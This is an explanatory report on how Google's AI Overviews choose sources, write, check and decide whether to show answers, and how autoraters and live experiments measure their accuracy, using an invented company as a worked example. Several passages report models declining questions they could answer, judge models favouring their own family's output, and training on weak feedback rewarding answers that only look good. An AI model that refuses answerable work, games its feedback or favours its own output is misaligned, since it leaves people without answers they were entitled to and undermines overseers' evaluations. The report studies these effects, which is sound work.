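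The older errors may well have influenced what the team does, even if they didn't create these particular vacancies. Deciding whether a summary is "appropriate to be displayed" closely resembles the work Google described after the rocks and glue answers. Search Engine Land reported at the time that Google aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where freshness and factual accuracy matter. Liz Reid also promised to keep improving "when and how we show AI Overviews". The senior job's emphasis on systematic improvement is also close to Reid's stated preference for fixes that help many queries at once.

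The resemblance is limited evidence that the errors prompted the postings. Any company that shows AI-written answers to billions of people would have to decide when to show them, measure their quality and investigate failures, whether or not its early mistakes had been mocked. Google had also tested AI Overviews extensively before their release, so some of this work must have begun before the screenshots appeared.

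The errors of 2024 therefore plausibly influenced the duties, but Google more likely opened the jobs because of growth, turnover or both. It advertised for the same team again in June 2026, and the goals in *Software Engineer III, AI Answers Quality* are almost unchanged, which looks more like steady recruitment than an emergency. Google hasn't published the team's size before and after December 2025, which would help to separate growth from turnover.

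## What could engineers change in how an answer is sourced, written and shown?

Google has since explained in more detail the system that engineers in the Cambridge jobs would work on. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Ranking Hub, Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*, reported on 24 November that Google had released a batch of documents about Search. The most relevant, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers how Google chooses the links in its AI answers and checks that responses and links are accurate.

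The job postings are much less specific. They list areas of work, such as signals, RAG, fine-tuning and deciding whether to show a summary, but no new designs. Any particular change, such as a better way to tell two companies apart, is therefore an inference about what the duties could include.

### One query, step by step

Suppose someone types "how much is Tarnbrook Instruments worth". Tarnbrook Instruments is an invented company that makes laboratory sensors, and only four pages on the web look relevant:

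- a local newspaper article from 2022, which reports that investors valued the company at $6 million
- a press release from 2025, in which the company announces that it has raised $8 million but gives no valuation
- a trade magazine article from 2025, which gives a valuation of $40 million
- a profile of Tarnbrook Investments, an unrelated property firm with assets of $900 million

The best available answer is $40 million as of 2025. The other three numbers are also accurate in their own contexts, and an overview could plausibly show any of them.

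| Step | What happens to the query | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked results | Google ranks pages and checks that they are relevant to the query | Documented |
| Query fan-out | The model may run related searches, perhaps "Tarnbrook funding round" | Documented, but these search words are invented |
| Extracts | Google gives the model snippets from the pages | Documented, but how Google picks each passage is inferred |
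| Writing | The model writes an answer from the web results | Documented, but how it chooses between $6 million and $40 million is inferred |
| Links | The system links to pages that support the answer | Documented, but a separate match for each sentence is inferred |
| Checks | Google's systems check the response before the user sees it | Documented, but a comparison of individual figures is inferred |
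| Display | Google shows the overview or only the ordinary results | Documented, but a numerical threshold is inferred |

The steps up to the checks follow the November document, which Schwartz quotes at length. The display policy comes from Google's March 2025 document, so it may not match the current system in every detail.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026), by the search-marketing agency RESONEO, describes a browser extension that records what Google sends to a user's computer with an AI answer. RESONEO found the user's own query in each of the 16 recordings it examined, but no related searches. In February the agency could still extract a full list of the pages behind an overview, but by July Google had stopped sending that list to the browser.

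### Finding the right pages

The postings ask engineers to use Google's existing search signals and to build new ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* quotes Google's Robby Stein as saying the company has "integrated all of the core search kind of signals" into its AI features. Stein also said that Google calls it a "loss" when an AI answer mixes up information.

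Google developed many of these signals to rank pages for people to open, and a good search result can still be a poor source for a one-line answer. Someone who opens the 2022 newspaper article can see how old it is, but the model gets only an extract. If the extract doesn't include the date, $6 million looks like the current value. A new signal could measure how suitable a passage is as a source for such an answer, for example by recording whether it includes a valuation and from what year.

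The year of the valuation matters more than the age of the page. A business directory might have updated its Tarnbrook entry last week and still give the old valuation of $6 million. The press release and the trade magazine article are equally recent, but only the article includes a valuation. RESONEO found dates attached to sources in AI Mode, so some date information reaches Google's AI products.

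The choice of passage also affects the answer. Suppose the trade magazine wrote that Tarnbrook would be worth $40 million "if it meets its sales targets". An extract that stopped at the number would omit the condition, much as the liver-test overviews omitted the patient's age and sex. Engineers could pass longer extracts to the model, but this would also give it more irrelevant text to misuse.

A signal that distinguishes companies with similar names would address the $900 million error. Google keeps a database of people, places and organisations called the Knowledge Graph, and RESONEO lists telling such entities apart as one of the database's uses. A large firm probably has an entry, but a sensor maker with three web pages about it may not. The system would then need clues from the text, such as the town, the founders' names or the industry.

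Engineers could require a page to name a company before it can support a claim about that company. Even this crude rule would have excluded the first source listed under the overview in the Munich case, which did not mention the publisher. The rule would need exceptions for pages that use an abbreviation or an old company name, but those seem manageable.

Query fan-out can reduce or worsen the confusion. A search for "Tarnbrook Instruments funding 2025" would probably find the trade magazine, while "Tarnbrook net worth" could bring up the property firm. Engineers could train the model to keep the full company name in every search.

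Google can discard many candidate pages between a search and an answer. Web Guide, an experimental Google feature that groups search results by theme, shows how many results it has analysed. For the query "what is a sd card", RESONEO inferred a pool of 45 candidates, of which Google analysed 21 and displayed 12. AI Overviews seem to use a separate system, so these numbers may not apply to them.

Google also has to do all this while the user waits. The judge's opinion in a US antitrust case against Google described an internal system called FastSearch, which gives a model abbreviated search results to write from. According to the passage RESONEO quotes, FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, "but the resulting quality is lower". RESONEO cautions that nobody has confirmed AI Overviews use it. If they do, engineers could improve some answers by letting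 the system spend more time on retrieval.

Other problems are outside the engineers' control. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Google documented a setting that lets website owners keep a whole site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. If the trade magazine used it, the only valuation of Tarnbrook left for an overview to use would be the outdated $6 million. It might then be best to show no overview.

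Changes to ordinary ranking can also unintentionally alter AI answers. Schwartz complained that Google announced a new Gemini model for Search a couple of days after starting to roll out its November 2026 ranking update. If the Tarnbrook answer had gone from right to wrong that week, outsiders could not have told which change caused it. Google's engineers would have had to test the two changes separately, which is presumably part of the work of guarding against regressions described in the postings.

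### Writing from the extracts

Better retrieval would still leave the model with several numbers to choose from. Engineers could fine-tune it by collecting many sets of extracts, pairing each set with a good answer, and adjusting the model until it tended to write similar answers. A good answer for Tarnbrook might be "A trade magazine put the company's value at $40 million in 2025." This uses a figure from the extracts, keeps the date, and doesn't confuse the company's value with the money it raised.

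The training examples should also include queries that the extracts don't answer, paired with responses stating that the extracts contain no answer. Otherwise the model learns to always give an answer, even if it has to make up what the extracts lack. This could explain many of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues counted.

The training that DeepMind researchers helped develop for AI Mode instead uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones, so nobody has to write the ideal answer in advance. Google also uses this training to encourage the model to fetch additional facts from sources such as the Knowledge Graph.

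The reward depends on both accuracy and support from the model's inputs, and these can conflict. If the system retrieved only the 2022 article, "Tarnbrook is worth $6 million" would be fully supported but out of date. Training can't fully make up for bad retrieval, and a reward that mostly measured support would train the model to repeat old pages.

Engineers can also change the model's written instructions. RESONEO quotes what it describes as leaked instructions for Gemini, which include "Never use your internal knowledge to answer the user's question." Engineers can edit such a sentence in minutes, whereas fine-tuning takes data and computing time. But models don't follow instructions reliably. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examines small RAG models given misleading retrieved text, and the failure named in its title might also occur with the Tarnbrook Investments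 profile.

Google can also change which model writes the answer. Since November 2025, it has sent simple questions to a faster version of Gemini and harder ones to a stronger version, according to RESONEO. "How much is Tarnbrook Instruments worth" looks simple until the sources disagree. A system that chose the model after retrieving the sources could account for the disagreement. Whether Google's system works this way is not public.

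When sources disagree, the overview could show the disagreement. In both postings, Google wants the team to handle ambiguous questions by showing "multiple perspectives where appropriate". This may refer mainly to matters of opinion, and applying it to conflicting facts is an inference, but the same approach would help when sources give different valuations for a company.

Training a model to report disagreement is hard because sources can differ for several reasons. The $6 million and $40 million valuations may both have been right, three years apart, so the overview should give the dates. The $8 million figure measures something else, so the overview should explain the difference or leave the figure out. The $900 million figure belongs to another company and shouldn't appear. A model that listed every number it found as a "perspective" would be worse than one that picked the most recent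 valuation.

In 2025, Google acknowledged the related problem that AI Mode might present two topics as equivalent when they aren't. It also said that if most pages on the web take one view, the answer may reflect that imbalance. Ten directories that copied the 2022 figure from each other could therefore outweigh one magazine that did its own reporting.

Google has used agreement between sources as a test before. In a 2022 blog post on information literacy, it explained how it checked the bold text above a featured snippet against other high-quality sources, even when they used different words. Its example was the time sunlight takes to reach Earth, 8⅓ minutes. Many independent pages give that figure, so their agreement is good evidence that it is correct. There may be only one good source about a small company, so a lack of agreement is little evidence that an answer is wrong.

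### Matching links and checking the draft

In the November document, Google calls the linking step "corroboration" and puts it after the writing, so a linked page isn't necessarily where the model got the information. If the model generated the $40 million figure from a pattern in its training, the system could still find the trade magazine afterwards and link to it. The figure would be correct in this case, but the same model might generate a wrong one for another company.

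Google's systems choose which links to show based on relevance, quality, a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, as well as whether a page supports the answer. They may therefore leave out the one page that contains a figure in the answer, as may have happened with the startup's two valuations. In RESONEO's Web Guide example, the text cited six documents that had no visible card of their own. Engineers could require a visible link for every figure, even if the result looked more cluttered.

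Google's systems then check the response before showing it. RESONEO's summary of the official documentation includes "grounding verification after generation", a check that the finished text matches its sources. Google's 2025 document also describes filters for spam, explicit material and content that breaks its policies. Those filters wouldn't stop a wrong valuation such as $900 million, because the figure isn't offensive.

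A grounding check that only looked for the number on a linked page would reject an invented figure such as $25 million, but it would accept "Tarnbrook is worth $8 million", because the press release gives $8 million as the amount raised. To reject that sentence, the system has to compare meanings as well as numbers. To reject the older valuation of $6 million, it also has to find the newer one. Each improvement takes more computing, and probably more time, for every one of a very large number of answers.

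### Deciding whether to show a summary

If a draft fails its checks, Google can rewrite it or show nothing. Both postings list "determining if summaries are appropriate to be displayed" as a duty, and "appropriate" covers more than accuracy. Google said in 2025 that it tried to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and that they might not appear for breaking news. For everything else, it said an overview should appear only if it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has "high confidence" in its quality.

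A short calculation shows how the two conditions fit together. Google hasn't published a formula like this, and its real systems surely take more into account. Let *p* be the probability that the overview is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer to the user, and *c* the cost of a wrong one. Both *b* and *c* are measured against showing only the ordinary results. On average, showing the overview is worth:

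*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Rearranging gives the rule that Google should show the overview only when:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, then *c* = *b* and the threshold is 0.5. That threshold might suit a question about which of two films came out first. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, then *c* = 19*b* and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

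Health queries need a threshold closer to the second figure. A right answer about a blood test may save the reader a few minutes on a hospital's website, but a wrong one may persuade someone with liver disease not to see a doctor. Patients are also less likely to notice a mistake than people asking about a film, so a wrong answer is more likely to harm them. The number 19 is only an illustration and may be far too low for some cancer questions.

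In its 2025 document, Google set "an even higher bar" for the reliability of sources on queries about health or money. It also said that overviews on many such queries advise people to consult an expert or verify the information. In the formula, that advice lowers *c* if people follow it.

The Tarnbrook query shows how hard it is to set *c*. A curious neighbour loses almost nothing from a wrong valuation, but someone about to buy shares in the company could lose a lot, and both might type the same words. Google would have to set one threshold for everyone who asks, including the few with the most to lose.

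An overview saves the user very little if the top search result already shows "valued at $40 million" in its extract. This smaller benefit *b* raises the threshold, so the overview has to be more reliable to be worth showing. This supports Google's first condition, that an overview should add something to the ordinary results.

A stricter threshold also has a drawback. For example, the system might draft answers to 1,000 queries and accurately estimate that 600 have a 98% chance of being right, 250 a 90% chance and 150 a 60% chance.

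| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews shown | 1,000 | 600 |
| Right answers shown | 903 | 588 |
| Wrong answers shown | 97 | 12 |
| Net benefit if *c* = *b* | 806*b* | 576*b* |
| Net benefit if *c* = 19*b* | −940*b* | 360*b* |

The stricter threshold removes 85 wrong answers and 315 right ones. For film trivia, users are better off with the lower threshold, because the extra right answers outweigh the extra mistakes. For health queries, the lower threshold does more harm than showing no overviews at all. Any single threshold for all of Search would therefore be wrong for many queries.

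The calculation assumes that the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If only 90% of the 600 most confident answers were correct, the 0.95 threshold would let through 60 wrong answers instead of 12, and the net benefit for health queries would fall from 360*b* to −600*b*. Engineers could correct for this by measuring the actual accuracy and moving the threshold. But if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, no threshold would help, because a higher one would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

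The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong. The liver-test ranges may have been correct numbers that misled particular patients, and a system that scored them as "right" would have shown them with high confidence.

### Whether models can tell when they lack an answer

Language-model researchers call declining to answer "abstention". *Sufficient Context* (2024), a Google study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, examined whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question, and found that models often answer even when it isn't. Text can be on topic and still be insufficient. The Tarnbrook press release, for example, is entirely about the company's finances, but nobody could work out the valuation from it.

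The questions in *Sufficient Context* all had answers. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) included questions that models should not have been able to answer. Its questions were about the video game Minecraft, which has a detailed wiki and regularly gains new features. The researchers let the models search only a copy of the wiki from 31 March 2025. They generated 700 questions answerable from that copy and 300 about features documented only later.

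One of the 300 questions was how many armour points "copper horse armor" gives. The answer is 4, but the frozen wiki covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B answered that the text did not contain the answer, which the researchers counted as correct. Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model, answered that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0 points. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 when it had no search results, but correctly declined to answer when it had them.

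The study tested 27 models. It ran those that can reason at length before answering with that setting on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. In 38 of them, a single search made the model significantly more likely to admit that it lacked the answer than no retrieval did. This supports Google's basic approach of writing from search results.

More elaborate retrieval was less helpful. When models could evaluate the results and request up to two more rounds of searching, they became significantly less likely to abstain from answering in 30 of the 40 configurations. Their accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Models also abstained less when given ten passages instead of five. Rewriting the query and reordering the results by relevance had the same effect on all 12 models tested.

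These results raise a concern about query fan-out, which also brings in more text on the topic. A model may take many relevant passages as a sign that the answer must be among them. Fan-out differs from every method in the study, and the web is much messier than a game's wiki, so the findings don't show that extra searches make overviews overconfident. But they do give Google's engineers a good reason to test for it.

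A better model may not solve the problem either. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model abstained when it should. Without retrieval, longer reasoning made 8 of the 13 models that offered it worse at abstaining when they should. They tended to switch from admitting uncertainty to denying that the item existed. The equivalent error for a small company would be an overview saying that Tarnbrook Instruments doesn't exist.

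Engineers could also fine-tune a model to abstain more often. But the training might make it more cautious on all questions without making it much better at telling which ones it can answer. That would be like raising the display rule's threshold without improving the confidence estimate. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar effect from instructions alone, when a prompt that restricted models to the supplied text made them decline many answerable questions.

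*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tested models in Japanese and English, found that many models made plausible but unsupported statements when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was notably good at abstaining in such cases. But the paper also found that models sometimes declined to answer when they had all the information they needed, and Claude had the strongest tendency to do so.

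All this makes it risky to leave the decision to the model that writes the answer. Google could make it separately, using evidence that the writing model doesn't control. For the Tarnbrook query, useful evidence would include whether a source states a valuation outright, how old it is, whether the company's name matches exactly, and whether a second draft from the same sources gives the same figure. An autorater could also supply a score. The postings mention signal creation, autoraters and display decisions, which together would fit this design but also many others.

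### General rules and single fixes

A display threshold applies to every query of a certain kind, including ones nobody has typed before. Google could instead block overviews for individual queries, as it appeared to do for two wordings of the liver-test question in January 2026. But if it blocked "how much is Tarnbrook Instruments worth", someone who typed "Tarnbrook Instruments valuation" could still see an overview that gives the figure as $900 million.

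Google says it prefers fixes that help many queries at once, and it takes the same approach to complaints from website owners. In November 2026 it introduced a new way for them to report problems with ranking updates. Schwartz notes that the reports are meant to help engineers find systemic faults, not to serve as appeals for individual sites.

An older example shows how a general rule can reduce a whole type of error. Someone once asked Google when Snoopy, the cartoon dog, assassinated Abraham Lincoln, and got a featured snippet with the correct date of the assassination. Google trained its systems to recognise questions with a false premise, rather than blocking just that one, and reported in 2022 that it had cut the number of snippets shown for such questions by 40%, which left most of them in place.

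General rules take longer to build than blocks on single queries, and they can make other answers worse. A rule that withheld overviews whenever sources gave different numbers would stop the Tarnbrook mistake, but it would also remove good overviews about populations, prices and sports records, where numbers differ because they change over time. Engineers therefore have to test the rule on many other queries before releasing it. A block on one query takes effect quickly and affects no other queries, so it is a reasonable stopgap for a dangerous health answer while engineers test the general fix.

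Google must sometimes fix particular errors one by one, as with the eight claims that the Munich court forbade it to repeat. Better handling of similar company names would make such claims less likely, but the court order bans them outright, so Google would also need a filter that blocks those claims however users phrase the query.

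## How do automatic raters and live experiments judge answers?

Engineers have to score many answers before and after they change how Google sources or writes an overview to know whether the answers got better. In the senior posting, Google asks for someone to "develop custom autoraters and improve existing ones", so it already had some autoraters by December 2025, in addition to the thousands of people who rate its search results by hand.

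### Google's human raters

Google had about 16,000 contract raters in November 2023, all employed by outside vendors, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Before they start, raters study a public manual and take a test on it. For each query, they score a page's quality, including how far its author and site deserve trust. They separately score how well the page meets the searcher's need, because a high-quality page may not answer the searcher's question. The September 2025 edition of the manual is 182 pages long and added examples for rating AI Overviews.

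Raters also compare the current system with a proposed one. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes a typical test as a few hundred queries with two versions of the results for each. Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side tests in 2023.

No single rating changes a page's ranking. Google pools the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, and one of its vice presidents estimated in court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. A fix that stops overviews from confusing two companies with similar names would barely change it. Engineers need narrower measurements for such faults, which may be what Google means by "custom" autoraters. One autorater might check only whether each figure has a source, and another might check whether the sources are about the right company.

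People also check answers slowly. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people paid to check single sentences from Gemini's answers got through about 25 an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 320 hours to check 1,000 overviews of eight sentences each, and the work would start again after the next change.

### Building an autorater

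An autorater is usually an LLM with written instructions. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) distinguishes autoraters that score one answer at a time from those that choose the better of two. Measuring an error rate requires the first kind.

The work begins with a rubric, a written list of what makes an answer good or bad. For the Tarnbrook query, the rubric might require the $40 million valuation with its date and rule out the $900 million one. A rubric for all queries has to be more general. In *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), a model scores answers on five dimensions, including factual correctness, consistency and completeness, and an answer that gets a zero on any of them fails, even if it scores well on the others.

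Completeness matters because a vague answer is easy to support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. In one example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response is that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document fully supports this response, but it is nearly useless to the user, so the benchmark has a separate check that disqualifies such responses.

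People then label a set of answers using the rubric. Engineers use some of these labels to write the model's instructions or fine-tune the model, and hold back the rest for a final test. Otherwise, they could adjust the autorater until it matched the examples they had, but learn little about how it handles new ones.

*HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy and security, describes this adjustment. The researchers refined the autorater until its correlation with human scores stopped improving. The correlation reached 0.96 on factual criteria (1 would be perfect) but only 0.78 on how the advice was delivered, which is more a matter of taste.

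An automatic rater's verdicts can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions of the instructions on answers that people had already labelled. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for one verdict on the whole answer, it passed 94% of the answers that contained unsupported claims. When they told it to check each sentence, quote the supporting text and be strict, it passed 32% of them, but the share of good answers it rejected rose from 1% to 17%.

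Engineers also have to repeat the test as the system changes, because a new writing model may make mistakes that the autorater was never tested on. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) replaced all three judge models within a year for the next version of the benchmark and checked the new ones against another set of human labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to test an autorater is to count how often it agrees with people. This is misleading when most answers are good. Suppose people label 1,000 answers and an autorater scores the same ones:

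| | Autorater flags | Autorater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People say good | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

They agree on 935 answers, or 93.5%. But an autorater that passed everything without reading it would agree on 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

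κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If the autorater flagged 12.5% of answers at random, it would agree with the human raters on "bad" for 0.10 × 0.125 = 1.25% of answers and on "good" for 0.90 × 0.875 = 78.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 80%, and kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. Kappa is 1 for a perfect autorater and 0 for the one that passes everything.

Human raters don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers who each picked the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), an autorater for data-analysis plans agreed with experts about as often (82.4%) as the experts agreed with each other (82.2%).

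### How well models judge factual support

The FACTS results are less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues gave candidate judges 320 long responses that people had already labelled. A response failed if any claim lacked support in the supplied document, and 68 responses failed. The counts and kappas below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Unsupported responses caught | Kappa |
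|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9% | 10 of 68 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | 33 of 68 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 46 of 68 | 0.32 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw agreement of any model tested, but it missed 58 of the 68 bad responses. The researchers instead chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using a measure that gives supported and unsupported responses equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed more than half of the bad responses. Google now has much newer models, which may well be better judges, but it has not published agreement figures for the autoraters it uses on AI Overviews.

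Judging whether one source supports one sentence is closer to checking the links in an overview. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 sentence-source pairs. GPT-4o and the human judges labeled each pair as full, partial or no support, and their labels matched 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, while the human judges found none in 35%.

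When another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges without seeing the earlier labels, that person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original human judge in 31%. The human judges had overlooked text in the middle of passages or seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o had missed the ends of sentences and confused police with security specialists. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard, and it helps to have several people label each answer and to review the cases where they differ.

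A model that can search the web does better, at least on single sentences. Jain and colleagues built one that splits a sentence into claims, looks for evidence on each, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters.

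People were still more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting 71.3% right against the model's 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when they could see the evidence the model had found, but not its verdict. Raters who saw the verdict relied on it too much. The benefit of seeing evidence also faded as raters gained practice, so a team using this method would have to keep checking that it still helps.

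### Known biases and their remedies

The bias most relevant to Google is a judge's preference for its own model family. Awuni and colleagues had models from four open families judge one another. A candidate got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges, although no judge scored its own text. The preference was largest for Google's Gemma, at 8.4 points. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict.

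Google's autoraters probably run on Gemini, as its answers do. Any bias toward Gemini's own writing should mostly cancel out if the old and new versions of the system use the same writing model. The bias matters more when the change being tested is a new writing model that is more similar to the autoraters' model.

Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own output 3.23% higher on average, so they averaged the scores of judge models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove errors that the judges share. In the TREC study, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed much more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

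The preference also varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some weaker Claude models, and the reverse in a small Llama model. It makes sense to measure each judge's preference against human labels before trying to correct it.

A rubric doesn't necessarily stop a model from favoring its own answers. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark. The bias was comparatively low on items that were easier to verify, so "Does the linked article say $40 million?" is a safer rubric item than "Is the answer well informed?"

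Judges that compare two answers are also affected by the order in which the answers appear. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, 55.4% of the verdicts changed. The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie, which removes the bias but discards any real preference in those cases. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the problem.

Autoraters are also known to favour long answers, lists and certain styles. Engineers can compare answers of similar length, or have the autorater score individual claims so that presentation matters less.

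### From flagged answers to an error rate

Even a fairly good autorater gives a misleading error rate if engineers simply count its flags. Suppose it flags 12% of answers, and human labels show that it catches 80% of bad answers and passes 95% of good ones. If the true share of bad answers is θ, the flags come from two sources:

0.12 = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

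Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are bad. The autorater catches 75 of them and also flags 45 good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for such errors with a method that statisticians devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

The raw flag rate also understates progress. If engineers halved the true error rate to 4.7%, the share of answers flagged would fall only from 12% to 8.5%, because the autorater would still wrongly flag 5% of good answers.

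The corrected figure is only as reliable as the human labels used to calculate it. If people had labelled 200 bad answers and 200 good ones to test this autorater, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 6% to 13%, however many answers the autorater then scored. Most of that uncertainty comes from the good answers, because they are much more common. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how many more answers of each kind to label.

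*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is small. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the FACTS test give a denominator of about 0.32, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about three points in the estimate.

The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an autorater for AI agents that handle transactions. The autorater recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. Without human labels, a reported error rate of 0% doesn't rule out a high actual rate.

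### Live experiments and sample size

Tests on stored queries can't show how people will react to a change, so Google also runs live experiments. They usually start with 0.1% of people and a control group, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. In 2023, the company ran 16,871 live experiments and launched 4,781 changes.

Suppose engineers want to know whether a change cuts the error rate from 9% to 8%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two error rates, the number of rated answers needed in each group is approximately:

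*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. For a fall from 9% to 8%, *n* is about 12,200. Detecting a fall from 9% to 8.5% would take about 50,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

This assumes perfect ratings. The autorater in the earlier example would flag 11.75% of answers in one group and 11% in the other, and detecting that smaller difference takes about 28,100 answers per group. A better autorater therefore makes experiments more accurate and reduces the number of answers they need.

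Google has plenty of answers to rate overall. If it writes nearly two billion overviews a day, 0.1% of users would see almost two million of them each day. But in narrow categories, such as questions about one kind of blood test, it may wait a long time for enough examples.

### Why clicks miss a confident falsehood

In live experiments, Google looks at what people click, how many searches they make, whether they abandon a query and how long they take to click. These measures work reasonably well for a list of links, where someone who finds nothing useful tends to search again.

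Live experiments are bad at detecting false answers that readers believe. Someone who is wrongly told that their liver test is normal may close the tab without clicking. Someone who got a correct answer would do the same, and both might say they were satisfied. A more accurate overview could even look worse if readers learn from it that the normal range depends on age and sex and then search again.

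Asking users whether an answer was right wouldn't help much. The paid raters in Jain and colleagues' study were wrong about a quarter of the time even though their task was to check facts, and most searchers put in less effort. Jain and colleagues also warn that training on unreliable human feedback can reward answers that only look good. A live experiment on AI answers therefore needs a separate factual check on a sample from each group, and a rule that more clicks can't make up for more false answers. Google hasn't said publicly how it weighs clicks against accuracy.

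### Protecting against regressions

A change can improve the average and still break answers that used to be right. Suppose health queries make up 5% of overviews and their error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. If the error rate for everything else falls from 9.2% to 7.9%, the overall rate falls from 9% to 8%. Engineers would have to measure health queries separately to notice that those answers got worse.

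A common safeguard is for engineers to run the old and new systems on the same stored queries, including ones that went wrong before, and examine every answer that changed. This also takes fewer ratings than testing each system on a separate group of queries. If the new system fixes 2% of answers and breaks 1%, about 2,350 shared queries are enough to detect the improvement. That means rating 4,700 answers, compared with 24,400 for two separate groups.

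But the stored answers go out of date. Tarnbrook's $40 million becomes wrong as soon as the company raises money at a new valuation, and an autorater with the old figure in its rubric would mark the correct answer as a mistake. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in their search benchmark by keeping only questions whose answers seemed unlikely to change within five years, but Google can't choose what people ask.

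To check that a launched change keeps working, as the postings require, engineers can leave a small group of users on the old version for some months. They have to keep the same autorater throughout the comparison or rescore the old answers with the new one. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter autorater would look like a decline in the answers.

### The raters' working conditions

Autoraters still depend on people's labels, and some of the people who rate Google's AI products complained about their treatment in 2025. In February the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint against GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary with about 1,800 employees who do rating, labelling and training work for those products. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union accused GlobalLogic of banning discussion of wages in its online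 forums while allowing other subjects unrelated to work.

The union also alleged that GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead on a team of "super-raters", for bringing up pay. Levario had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions, and said that managers deleted posts about working conditions. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged staff to post memes but to keep talk of money and days off for one-on-one conversations. US law protects employees' right to discuss these subjects with each other.

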